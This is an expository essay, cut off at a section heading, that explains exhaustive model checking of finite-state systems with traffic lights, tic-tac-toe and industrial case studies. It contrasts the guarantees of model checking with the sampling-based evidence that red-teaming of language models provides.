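# Exhaustive state checking, sampling, and what red-teaming can claim to cover in a language model

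## States, reachability and coverage

Explicit-state model checking is an automated way of verifying that a computer system meets a requirement. A program called a model checker starts from a precise description of the system, generates every situation the system can get into, and tests each one. Engineers have used the method since the 1980s to check communication protocols, chip designs and spacecraft software. Red-teaming is the practice of searching for inputs that make a system misbehave. AI companies and outside evaluators use it to look for dangerous behaviour in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both methods can end with a report that no violation was found, but that result means something different in each case. Explaining the difference requires a few definitions from computer science.

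### States and transitions

The *state* of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it can do next. For a traffic light, that may be just the current colour. For a running program, it is the value of every variable plus the program counter, which marks the next instruction. A *transition* is a permitted step from one state to another, and a *starting state* is one in which the system can begin.

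It is easy to leave something out of the state, such as how far each process in a program has got. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), a standard textbook, describes three processes that share a number x. The first adds 1 if x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 if x equals 200. x can fall below 0 even though each process checks it before changing it. Suppose x is 200 and the second process has just checked that x is above 0. Before it subtracts, the third process resets x to 0. The subtraction then goes through, and x becomes −1. Someone who recorded only x would have logged "x = 0" and seen no danger, because a subtraction can't normally begin from 0 and the log wouldn't show that one was already under way.

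A *configuration* is any assignment of values to the system's variables, whether or not the system can ever arrive at it. A *reachable state* is either a starting state or one that some sequence of transitions leads to from a starting state. Counting configurations takes only multiplication and doesn't require knowing what the program does, but counting reachable states requires following the transitions. *Transition Systems*, a set of lecture slides (Katoen, 2019), describes a program with 10 locations in its code, three true-or-false variables and five variables that each hold a digit, which makes 10 × 2³ × 10⁵ = 8,000,000 configurations (the slides mistakenly print 800,000).

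### Two traffic lights

Two traffic lights control a crossroads. Each cycles from red to green to amber and back to red, and both start red. Only one light changes at a time, and a light may leave red only while the other is red. Each light has three colours, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 configurations.

From red–red (first light, then second), there are two possible steps, to green–red or to red–green. In green–red, the second light can't move because the first is not red, so the only step is to amber–red. The second light still can't move there, so the only step is back to red–red. The other branch mirrors this one, going from red–green to red–amber and back to red–red. These steps lead to no other states, so the system has five reachable states and six transitions between them. A model checker finds the reachable states in the same way, by systematic search.

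| | Second red | Second green | Second amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First red** | reachable (start) | reachable | reachable |
| **First green** | reachable | unreachable | unreachable |
| **First amber** | reachable | unreachable | unreachable |

"Both green" is one of the four missing configurations. The lights could only reach it from green–red or red–green, by one light leaving red while the other is green, and the rule forbids that. The other three are also unreachable, because every step into them either breaks the rule or starts from another of the four.

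Reachability depends on both the rules and the starting states. If the lights could change at the same instant, both could leave red together, since each would be red when the other left, and green–green would be one step from the start. If a technician switched the lights on at green–green, all nine configurations would be reachable under the same rule.

Baier and Katoen work through some less toy-like cases, in which two processes must never use a shared resource at once. Each process is either busy elsewhere, waiting for the resource or using it. If a single lock controls access, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations, of which 8 are reachable. Peterson's algorithm, a well-known alternative from 1981, replaces the lock with three two-valued variables. That makes 72 configurations, and only 10 are reachable. In neither system does a reachable state have both processes using the resource.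 (In chess the gap between arrangements of the pieces and positions that play can produce is vastly larger.)

"The lights are never both green" is an example of a *safety property*, a statement that something bad never happens. The term comes from Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which separated safety properties from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. One reachable bad state is enough to refute "never both green". Baier and Katoen reserve the word "invariant" for properties that can be checked one state at a time, because some safety properties concern the order of events. A cash machine must not pay out before the customer has entered a correct PIN, but you can't tell from a single state in which it is paying out whether the customer has done so. The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state,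 here a single bit recording whether the customer has entered the correct PIN, so that one bad state is again enough to refute the property.

A system can also satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. Two traffic lights stuck on red are never both green, and a chatbot that refuses every request never gives dangerous advice. So a safety result, however strong, is no evidence that the system is useful.

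### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, units from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of one or a punctuation mark. The user's text and any instructions from the developer form the *prompt*. The *prefix* is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the model uses it to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

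A standard formula turns the scores into next-token probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the *temperature*. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again on the longer prefix. It stops when the model produces a special end marker or the text hits a length limit.

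Suppose that after the words "The light turned" only three tokens were possible, with probabilities of 0.60 for "red", 0.30 for "green" and 0.10 for "amber" at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they give about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and lowering it shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token. Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so by convention the software takes the highest-scoring token.

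The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prefix before it. A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. Because each new token becomes part of the prefix, sampling a different token early on changes the probabilities of all later tokens. Two runs from the same prompt can start with the same sentence, yet one can end up refusing while the other gives a recipe.

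As long as the model and its settings stay fixed, the prefix corresponds to a state in model checking, and appending a token corresponds to a transition.

### Red-teaming and oracles

A red team may consist of people, scripts, or other language models that write attacking prompts. The basic unit of its work is a trial, in which the red team chooses a prompt, the model under test responds, and the response is judged on whether it violates the property.

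An *oracle* is the rule, program or judge that decides whether a response is a violation. Ordinary software testing needs one too. Baier and Katoen write that people usually compare the program's actual output with the output in the specification. The oracle for the traffic lights is trivial, since anyone can check two colours. An oracle for a property like "the model never gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent" is hard to build. A keyword filter would flag a refusal that names the chemical and pass instructions that used a code word for it. A human chemist would do better, but slowly, and two chemists might disagree about what counts as "usable". The results leave out any violation the oracle misses, so "no violation seen" means only that this oracle recognised none.

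### Two kinds of claim

If a model-checking run finishes without finding a violation, it supports the claim that no reachable state of the system violates the property. Red-teaming that finds no violation in n trials supports only the claim that none occurred in those trials, which would still be true if trial n + 1 produced a disastrous one.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) gave the classic statement of the difference in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from an argument about a circuit in his university's machine that multiplied two 27-bit integers, though people often quote the line on its own. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of such integers, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take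 more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra argued that testers who treat the circuit as a black box can only do "testing by sampling", which may miss whole classes of critical cases. He proposed reasoning from the circuit's internal structure instead.

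The claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs is slightly too strong. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, the programmer Hillel Wayne points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. Even an incomplete test suite proves the absence of bugs for the inputs it tried. This second point assumes that the function always gives the same output for the same input. A language model sampled at a temperature above 0 doesn't always do that, so a clean response to a prompt doesn't guarantee that the next response to the same prompt will be clean.

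Baier and Katoen report that model checking exposed five previously undiscovered errors in one module of the controller for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testers missed a bug elsewhere that was identical to one model checking had found, and it caused a deadlock (parts of a program waiting on one another forever) during a flight experiment 96 million km from Earth. Bugs of this sort appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. A tester has to trigger that order to find the bug, whereas a model checker goes through every reachable state, including the rare ones.

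A weakness of model checking is that it verifies a description of the system, whereas red-teaming runs the system itself. If an electrician has wired the crossing so that the second light ignores the first, the proof about the described lights is still valid even though the crossing is dangerous.

### Coverage

*Coverage* is the fraction of a stated whole that someone has examined. The choice of that whole, the denominator, is easy to overlook.

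Suppose a tester watches the crossing while the first light goes through one cycle. The tester sees three states: red–red, green–red and amber–red. That is 3 of the 9 configurations (33%), or 3 of the 5 reachable states (60%). The tester has also seen 3 of the 6 transitions (50%). All three figures are correct, but a reader can't interpret "60% coverage" unless the tester adds "of the reachable states". Nine is also a poor denominator for this system, because even a tester who had seen everything the lights can do would have covered only 5 of 9.

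The smaller denominator, the number of reachable states, is usually more informative but harder to determine. With the bad wiring, the second light can leave red whatever the first is doing, so green–green is one step from green–red and all nine configurations are reachable. The tester's log of that first cycle could still be identical, with the same three states in the same order and no violation, but those states would cover 33% of the reachable states instead of 60%. The tester couldn't tell the two cases apart from the log. They would need to know already that the wiring was sound to know that the right denominator was five.

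## How a model checker visits every reachable state

A model checker starts by expanding each starting state, which means finding its successors (the states one transition away). It then expands each new state it finds, until no new ones turn up. It keeps every state found so far in a *visited set* and the states it has yet to expand in a *queue*.

```
visited = empty set
queue = empty list

for each starting state s:
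    visit(s, parent = none)

while queue is not empty:
    s = remove the first state in queue
    for each successor t of s:
        if t is not in visited:
            visit(t, parent = s)

report "no reachable state violates the property"

visit(t, parent):
    add t to visited and record its parent
    if t violates the property:
        follow the parents back to a starting state,
        report that path and stop
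    add t to the end of queue
```

For the two traffic lights, the queue starts with red–red. It is empty once the search has expanded all five reachable states, because the last two, amber–red and red–amber, lead only to red–red, which is already in the visited set. With the bad wiring, in which the second light ignores the first, expanding green–red also produces green–green. The search stops there and follows the parents back to print the path red–red, green–red, green–green. Such a path is called a *counterexample*, and an engineer can replay it step by step to see what went wrong.

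The search adds new states to the end of the queue, so it handles every state one step from the start before any state two steps away, and so on. This is called *breadth-first* search, and it guarantees that the first counterexample found is a shortest one. *Depth-first* search, which always expands the newest state, would reach the same states, but the path it finds to a violation might be thousands of steps long even when a three-step path exists.

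The model checker TLC works in this breadth-first way. *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) presented it as a tool for TLA+, Lamport's mathematical language for describing systems. According to the paper, TLC is guaranteed to find the shortest path only when it runs on a single thread, because several threads sharing one queue can finish out of order.

### Why the search misses nothing

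The search always stops if the system has finitely many reachable states. A state enters the queue only when it is added to the visited set, and nothing leaves the visited set, so each state enters the queue at most once. Every round of the main loop removes one state from the queue, so the queue eventually empties and the loop ends.

If the queue is empty and the search has reported no violation, the property holds in every reachable state. The search tests the property on each state it visits, so we only need to show that it has visited every reachable state. Suppose it missed one. A path of transitions leads to that state from a starting state. The starting state is in the visited set and the missed state isn't, so somewhere along the path a visited state u comes directly before an unvisited state v. But u joined the queue when the search visited it, and the queue is now empty, so the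 search must have expanded u. Expanding u would have put v in the visited set, which contradicts v being unvisited.

The proof assumes that the tool computes every successor, that the search runs until the queue is empty, and that every lookup in the visited set is correct. People who model-check large systems often give up one of the last two assumptions to save time or memory.

### Tic-tac-toe

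Tic-tac-toe is small enough to enumerate. Each of the nine cells is empty, X or O, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 configurations. The board is the whole state, since counting the marks tells you whose turn it is. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) explored the game with three versions of a search program.

The simplest version has no visited set. It tries every legal move from the empty board, then every reply, and so on until each game ends. This produces a tree with 549,946 nodes, one for each sequence of moves, of which 255,168 are finished games. The tree has 28 times as many nodes as there are configurations because many sequences lead to the same position. For example, the 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 ways to play the first four moves produce only 756 positions, since each player can make their two moves in either order.

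With a visited set, the program stores 5,478 positions. If it also treats a board and its rotations and reflections as one position, it stores 765.

| Version of the search | Positions generated, repeats included | Positions kept |
|---|---|---|
| No visited set | 549,946 | 549,946 |
| Repeats merged | 16,168 | 5,478 |
| Repeats and symmetric boards merged | 2,271 | 765 |

Merging repeated positions saves the most storage, cutting the number of positions kept by a factor of 100. Symmetry cuts it by a further factor of 7. Merging saves less work than storage, because the program has to generate a repeat before it can recognise it, but it still cuts the work by a factor of 34, compared with 7 for symmetry.

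In tic-tac-toe the visited set only saves time, since no game lasts more than nine moves. The traffic lights keep returning to red–red, so without a visited set the search would never end.

A safety property for this game might be that the players never both have three in a row. Some of the 19,683 configurations violate it, such as one with a row of X's above a row of O's, but none of the 5,478 reachable positions do, because play stops at the first win.

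### State explosion

A system of n components, each with k possible states, has up to kⁿ states. Each extra component multiplies that limit by k, a problem called *state explosion*. How many of these states are reachable depends on how tightly the components constrain one another. For example, a junction with 40 traffic lights, each red, amber or green, has 3⁴⁰ configurations, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. If all the lights start red, only one changes at a time, and a light can leave red only while all the others are red, then only 81 configurations are reachable, because at most one light can be green or amber.

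If the same 40 lights are instead split between 20 unconnected crossroads, two at each, every crossroads still has five reachable states. These can occur in any combination, so the whole system has 5²⁰ reachable states, or about 95 trillion. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues report in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) that TLC explored roughly a million states a minute on a cloud server. At that rate, TLC would take about 180 years to explore every state of the 20 crossroads.

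Here it makes sense to check one crossroads on its own. But real components usually interact at least a little, so tools need ways to skip states that don't affect the result.

### Symmetry and independent steps

*Symmetry reduction* keeps one representative of each group of states that differ only by a swap of interchangeable parts. Lomont's program reads each board as a number in base 3, works out the number for all eight rotations and reflections, and keeps the smallest. The saving is slightly less than a factor of 8 because some boards, such as the empty one, look the same after a rotation. The saving can be far larger in systems with many identical parts. If the 20 crossroads are identical, the checker only needs to track how many have both lights red, how many have one green and how many have one amber, which reduces 95 trillion states to 231.

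For the verdict to stay correct, the swap has to turn starting states into starting states, transitions into transitions, and bad states into bad states. If a path leads from a starting state to a bad state, the search may drop the second state on the path, but it keeps a swapped version of it. A swapped version of the third state is one transition away from that. The same reasoning applies at each later step, so the search reaches a swapped version of the bad state, which is also bad.

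The argument fails if the property isn't symmetric. "X never opens in the bottom-right corner" is false, but Lomont's program keeps only the top-left opening to represent all four corners, so it would find no counterexample. In TLC, the user declares which values are interchangeable, and a wrong declaration can hide a bug.

*Partial-order reduction* shrinks the search when the order of some steps makes no difference. Suppose ten processes each have a single private step, which sets their own flag from 0 to 1. They can take these steps in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A search that follows only one order passes through 11 states and still ends with all ten flags at 1.

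Two steps are independent if neither can enable or disable the other and both orders lead to the same state. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring independent steps turns any path the search left out into one it explored. Each swap changes only the state between the two steps, so the search reaches the same verdict as long as the property doesn't depend on that state. If the property were "the second flag is never up while the first is down", a search that always raised the first flag before the second would miss the violation. Tools therefore have to give separate treatment to steps that affect the property.

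Cycles cause a subtler problem. Suppose the property concerns crossroads 7, but the search always moves crossroads 1 first because its steps are independent of everything else. Crossroads 1 goes through its five states and returns to red–red, which is already in the visited set. The queue is then empty, so the search ends without ever moving crossroads 7. To prevent this, the search must explore every possible step from at least one state on each cycle. SPIN, a model checker that Gerard Holzmann and others began developing at Bell Labs in 1980, offers partial-order reduction to save time and memory.

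### Fingerprints and single bits

Symmetry and partial-order reduction preserve the guarantee when used correctly, but some ways of shrinking the visited set do not. Holzmann's *An analysis of bitstate hashing* (1996) puts a typical state at about 1,000 bits, so 10 million states would take up around a gigabyte of memory. *Hash compaction* saves space by storing a short *fingerprint* of each state instead of the state itself. A hash function computes the fingerprint by scrambling the state into a number of fixed length, which is 64 bits in TLC.

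Occasionally two different states have the same fingerprint. The search then mistakes the second for one it has already visited and skips it, without testing the property on it or working out its successors. N states make about N²/2 pairs, and with b-bit fingerprints each pair has a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of colliding. So the probability of at least one collision, while it is small, is approximately

P ≈ N² / 2ᵇ⁺¹.

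With 64-bit fingerprints, the chance of a collision among a million states is about 3 in 100 million. For a billion states it is 2.7%, because a thousand times as many states make a million times as many pairs. With 32-bit fingerprints, even a million states would produce more than a hundred collisions.

At the end of a run, TLC prints an estimate of the probability that two distinct states had the same fingerprint. In *Fingerprint collision probability?*, a post on a TLA+ forum, McCauliff (2019) asked whether the number was worth worrying about. Markus Kuppe, a TLC developer, replied that the formula is d × (g − d) / 2⁶⁴, where d is the number of distinct states and g is the number generated, including repeats. The formula assumes that the hash function spreads states perfectly evenly, so TLC also prints a second estimate based on the closest pair of fingerprints it saw. Kuppe advised anyone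 still worried to run the search again with a different hash function. Two states that collide under one function are very unlikely to collide under another.

SPIN can reduce memory use further with *bitstate hashing*, which Holzmann introduced in 1987. It stores the visited set as a row of bits, all initially 0. For each state, h different hash functions pick h positions in the row, and the search sets those bits to 1. If they were all 1 already, the search treats the state as visited. Holzmann's approximation puts the average chance of wrongly skipping a state at no more than about (hN/M)ʰ / (h + 1) for N states and M bits, provided hN is less than M.

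A search of a million states might use 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, which is a tenth of what storing the states whole would need. With one hash function, the search would wrongly skip up to about 5,000 states, with two about 130, and with three about 7. SPIN used two by default when Holzmann wrote, as a compromise between coverage and running time. Dillinger and Manolios (2004), in *Fast and Accurate Bitstate Verification for SPIN*, argued that two was often too few. In one of their examples, a third function cut the probability of skipping at least one state from 99% to under 3%. More functions aren't always better, because each one takes time to compute and fills the row of bits faster.

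Holzmann compared the two methods on a communication protocol with 427,567 reachable states, which took 72 megabytes to store in full. The bitstate searches used two hash functions.

| Memory (MB) | States stored, bitstate hashing | States stored, 64-bit fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 | 427,459 (99.97%) | 427,567 (100%) |
| 2.09 | 427,097 (99.9%) | 262,144 (61%) |
| 1.05 | 425,576 (99.5%) | 131,072 (31%) |
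| 0.52 | 420,961 (98.5%) | 65,536 (15%) |
| 0.26 | 366,438 (86%) | 32,768 (8%) |

With enough memory, hash compaction, which stores a fingerprint of each state, is the better choice. According to Dillinger and Manolios, at around 36 bits per state it has a good chance of covering every state, while the standard bitstate settings still miss some. But a table of fingerprints eventually fills up, whereas bitstate hashing gets worse gradually because states can share bits. Holzmann argued for bitstate hashing because nobody knows N, the number of reachable states, before the search, or can tell in advance whether the fingerprints will fit.

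A collision may hide no bug, because the skipped state may be harmless and the search may reach its successors by another route. Collisions can't create a false alarm, because the search tests the property on real states, not on fingerprints. A counterexample from a bitstate search is therefore as valid as any other. But a clean result no longer proves that the property holds, because the missing states, such as the 108 in the first row of the table, could include the only bad one.

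### Model checking in industry

In 1999 Yu and colleagues reported using TLC to check the rules that keep processors' copies of memory consistent in a Compaq multiprocessor design. A search of about 12 million states took 7.5 hours. TLC found about two dozen errors in the engineers' description, two of which were also in the hardware design.

Writing such descriptions used to take experts months. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) used AI coding agents to write them in TLA+ for 48 open-source systems, including the database MongoDB and a library that the GCC compiler uses to run programs in parallel. TLC searched the descriptions for violations, and the agents then tried to reproduce each one in the real code. This last step mattered because nearly half of the violations came from mistakes in the description or the property rather than in the software.

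The project found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68. TLC's searches found 200 of the 249, and the agents noticed the rest while reading and modelling the code. One of the 249 was a deadlock that had been in the GCC library for at least five years. It occurs only if a thread wakes at a particular moment while work is still outstanding, and ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger that timing.

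One of the two largest searches covered part of CometBFT, software that lets a network of computers agree on a shared record. TLC generated 1.9 billion states, of which 393 million were distinct. If that was a single search, the chance of a fingerprint collision is 0.4% by the formula based on pairs and about 3% by TLC's own formula. TLC's figure is higher because it counts each of the 1.5 billion repeats as another chance of a false match, although a state already in the visited set can't be falsely matched.

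Few of these searches could run until the queue was empty. TLC explored most of the models breadth-first to a set depth, which can prove only that no violation lies within that many steps of the start. Because many bugs lay deeper, Cheng and colleagues also had TLC follow long random paths. Breadth-first search found 187 of the 200 bugs, and random paths found the other 13. The typical counterexample was only nine steps long, but that is weak evidence that most bugs are shallow, since a depth-limited search can't find bugs beyond its limit.

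Howard and colleagues ran exhaustive searches on the Confidential Consortium Framework, Microsoft's platform for running applications across servers that don't fully trust one another. They first had to limit how many client requests, leadership terms and changes to the group of servers the model allowed. TLC still explored about 100 million states, while the project's own tests reached between 1,000 and 10,000.

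The first bug took 48 hours to find on a 128-core machine. While the group was changing, the servers counted votes incorrectly, so two of them could become leader in the same term. The bug had caused no trouble in production because the operators happened to add and remove servers one at a time. The team eventually found six serious bugs in how the servers reach agreement by combining exhaustive search with random simulation and comparisons between the model and logs from the running code. Exhaustive search was too slow to repeat after every code change unless they restricted the model even further, so for routine checks they used simulation, which explores as many random paths as it can in a fixed time.

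## Why the guarantee needs a finite, discrete and affordable space

The proof that the search misses nothing rests on five assumptions about the system:

- It has finitely many reachable states.
- An algorithm can decide whether two states are the same.
- An algorithm can list every successor of a state, and the list ends.
- The model checker begins with a complete list of the starting states.
- The description includes the *environment*, which means everything outside the system that affects it, such as users, networks and the passage of time.

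The two traffic lights satisfy all five, but many ordinary programs don't.

### Counters, clocks and keyboards

Jhala and Majumdar (2009), in *Software Model Checking*, a survey of the field, give a tiny program with infinitely many reachable states:

```
i := 0
while i ≥ 0:
    i := i + 1
error
```

Adding 1 to a non-negative number can't make it negative, so the program never reaches the error line. Enumeration can't prove this because the search visits i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its queue never empties. If there were a violation at i = 5,000, breadth-first search would still find it. On a system like this one, the search eventually finds any bug that exists, but it can never show that there are none.

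All this treats i as a mathematical integer. On a computer whose 32-bit integers wrap round, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648, so the loop ends and the program reaches the error. This version of the program has finitely many states, and a search would reach the error in about a day and a half at a million states a minute, TLC's speed on a cloud server. With 64-bit integers the number of states would still be finite, but the search would take 17 million years, which is too long to be of practical use.

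Real-valued variables cause trouble sooner. Suppose a light may turn from green to amber at any moment between 30 and 60 seconds after turning green. The state must then include the time since the light turned green, which is a real number. After the light turns green, the next state could be "green for 1 second", "green for half a second", "green for a quarter of a second" and so on, so the search never finishes expanding that one state. Comparing states is also difficult, because two numbers may agree to a million decimal places and differ in the next. A program that compares them digit by digit can detect a difference but can never confirm that they are equal.

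Even in ordinary software, a checker can fail to recognize a state it has already explored, because the same data can sit at different memory addresses on different runs. CMC, a model checker for C programs that Jhala and Majumdar describe, converts each state to a standard form before comparing it with earlier ones, so that it doesn't keep exploring the same state.

Users can also type anything. A text box that accepts exactly 100 characters from the 95 on a standard keyboard allows about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ entries, and each is a separate transition. VeriSoft, a tool from 1997 that runs a real program under every possible ordering of its processes, avoids this problem by holding the user's inputs fixed. A run that finds no errors therefore covers every ordering, but only for the inputs the tester supplied.

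A missing piece of the environment is harder to notice than an excess of states, because the search still finishes and nothing in its result reveals the omission. If ambulance drivers can turn a light green by remote control and the description of the crossroads leaves this out, the model checker visits its five states and reports no violation. Leaving out a starting state has the same effect.

### Why no method works for every program

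A cleverer algorithm can settle some of the cases that enumeration can't, but no algorithm can settle them all. This follows from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops when run on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case.

Suppose a program H could determine whether any program stops on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

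Suppose instead that some model checker, R, could always determine whether a system can reach a bad state. We could then use R to find out whether a program P stops on an input x. We would add a variable called "done" that starts as false, and an instruction at the end of P that sets it to true. If we define the bad state as one in which "done" is true, P started on x can reach it if and only if P stops on x. R would therefore solve the halting problem, so R can't exist either.

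The theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or, if nothing outside it interferes, return to an earlier state, which a visited set detects. The theorem also does not rule out methods that work on particular programs. In the counter program, i starts at 0, adding 1 keeps it at 0 or above, and the error requires i to be below 0. The condition "i ≥ 0" is an *inductive invariant*, meaning it holds in every starting state and no transition can make it false. It therefore holds in every reachable state, so we can rule out the error without visiting those states.

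Jhala and Majumdar describe two compromises for when a tool cannot get an exact answer. The tool can explore only part of what the system can do. Any bug it finds is then real, but a clean result proves nothing about the unexplored part. Alternatively, the tool can explore everything the system can do along with some behaviors it can't. A clean result is then a proof, but an apparent bug may be something the real system never does.

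### Infinite systems with finite descriptions

Some infinite systems can be checked exhaustively without compromise, because their states fall into finitely many classes that behave alike. Alur and Dill (1994) showed this for systems with real-valued clocks in *A theory of timed automata*. A *timed automaton* has finitely many locations and finitely many clocks, all running at the same rate. A transition may reset clocks to zero, and it may require a clock's reading to lie within certain limits. One of their examples is a channel that delivers every message between 3 and 5 time units after receiving it.

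If a system has one clock and its rules compare that clock only with whole numbers up to 5, then the readings 3.2 and 3.7 are interchangeable, because both allow the same steps now and both next reach exactly 4. The readings fall into 12 classes: the six whole numbers from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. With several clocks, a class must also record which clock will reach its next whole number first. The number of classes is still finite, so a model checker can search them in the usual way, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the system's description. However, Alur and Dill proved that no algorithm can decide for every system of this kind, called a timed automaton, whether it permits every possible timed sequence of events.

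*Well-structured transition systems* are another such family. They can grow without limit, but adding more parts never blocks a step that was possible before. An example is the lock that kept two processes from using a resource at once, extended to allow any number of processes. A state is now three counts: free locks, processes waiting, and processes using the resource. A process can arrive and wait, a waiting process can take a free lock and start using the resource, and a process that finishes frees its lock. The system starts with one free lock and no processes.

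We can check this system by searching backwards from the bad states, those with at least two processes using the resource. The system enters such a state when a waiting process takes a free lock while another process is using the resource. Since a process can arrive at any time, any state with a free lock and a process using the resource is dangerous. So is any state with two free locks, because one process could arrive and take the first. Searching further back finds no new patterns. The starting state has only one free lock and nobody using the resource, so it fits none of these patterns, and the lock works however many processes arrive. Dickson's lemma, a theorem about lists of whole numbers, guarantees that this kind of backward search eventually runs out of new patterns.

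### Abstraction and refinement

When a system doesn't belong to a convenient family, engineers can build an *abstraction*, a smaller model that groups many states into one. An abstraction is *sound* if any safety property proved of it also holds for the original. Engineers usually ensure this by allowing a step from one group to another whenever some state in the first has a transition to some state in the second. A group counts as bad if it contains a bad state, and as a starting group if it contains a starting state. Every real path then has a matching path through the groups, so if no path from a starting group reaches a bad group, the original system can't reach a bad state from a starting state.

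Merging states can add paths that the real system doesn't have. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow are merged into one state called "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The abstract light can then stay on "go" forever, although the real one always returns to red.

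Clarke and colleagues automated the search for a grouping that is fine enough to give the right answer. Their method is a loop:

1. Build a coarse abstraction, grouping states that the conditions in the program and the property don't tell apart.
2. Model-check the abstraction. If it has no violation, neither does the original system, and the tool stops.
3. If there is a counterexample, replay it on the original. Take all the real starting states in its first group, follow their real transitions into the second group, and continue. If any real states are left at the end, the counterexample is genuine and the tool reports it.
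4. If the replay runs out of real states, the counterexample is *spurious*. Split the last group the replay reached, separating the states it arrived in from those that have a transition to the next group. Then go back to step 2.

In one example, 12 numbered states form four groups of three, and the abstract counterexample passes through the groups in order. Replaying it on the real system starts with states 1, 2 and 3 and continues to 4, 5 and 6. In the third group, the replay reaches only state 9, which has no transition to the fourth. The abstraction allowed the step to the fourth group because state 7, also in the third group, has such a transition, but no real path leads to 7. Putting 7 and 9 in separate groups removes the false alarm.

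The loop always ends on a finite system, because each split makes the groups smaller and no group can have fewer than one state. In the worst case, the tool checks the original system. Finding the split that creates the fewest groups is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues use a faster method that may create more than necessary. They tried the tool on a Fujitsu multimedia processor design that had about 500 one-bit memory elements and that two other model checkers had failed to verify. The tool needed three rounds of refinement and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

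Abstraction also works on some programs with unlimited integers. Jhala and Majumdar describe a simplified function from a network driver that repeatedly takes a lock and copies a number called "new" into another called "old". It may then release the lock and add 1 to "new". It leaves the loop only when the two numbers are equal, and it must hold the lock at that point. An abstraction that records only whether the function holds the lock can't prove that it does. One that also records whether the numbers are equal can, because at the end of each round the function holds the lock exactly when the numbers are equal. Two yes-or-no facts replace infinitely many pairs of integers. For some other infinite systems, refinement never ends. If it always ended, it would solve the halting problem.

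### Bounded model checking

*Bounded model checking* looks only at the first k steps. The tool doesn't visit states one by one. It writes a single logical formula, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ)).

I(s₀) means that s₀ is a starting state, T(s₀, s₁) means that the system can move from s₀ to s₁, and B(s₀) means that s₀ is bad. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that there is none, the system has no violation within k steps. User inputs can stay in the formula as unknowns, so one run of the solver can cover all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit input without trying each one.

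Finding no violation within k steps does not rule out one at step k + 1. For the crossroads, k = 2 is enough because every reachable state is at most two steps from red–red, but showing this takes a separate argument. For the counter with 32-bit integers, the shortest counterexample is more than two billion steps long, which is beyond any practical bound.

A language model's context window limits how long the text can get. A search up to that limit would be complete for a single conversation, if it were feasible.

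### Counting token sequences

Formally, a language model meets the requirement of a finite, discrete space. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) describe a model as a *Markov chain*, a system in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The states are all token sequences that fit in the context window. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, they count about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions.

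They also built a tiny model with few enough states to enumerate. It had a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They ran the model on all 14 sequences to get its complete table of transition probabilities.

A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vⁿ sequences of length n. The table below is based on a realistic V of 100,000 and a hypothetical checker that judges a million sequences a minute.

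| Length in tokens | Number of sequences | Time to judge them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 1 week |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 1,900 years |
| 9 | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10³³ years |
| 20 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁸⁸ years |
| 1,000,000 | 10^5,000,000 | about 10^4,999,988 years |

There are about as many possible sequences of nine tokens, or perhaps seven English words, as there are legal chess positions, and some models accept a million tokens. A machine 100,000 times as fast could check sequences only one token longer in the same time. Most of these sequences are gibberish, and the table counts them even if a model would never produce them. They still matter because a user could type them, and the user's input is part of the environment.

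### Why prefixes never merge

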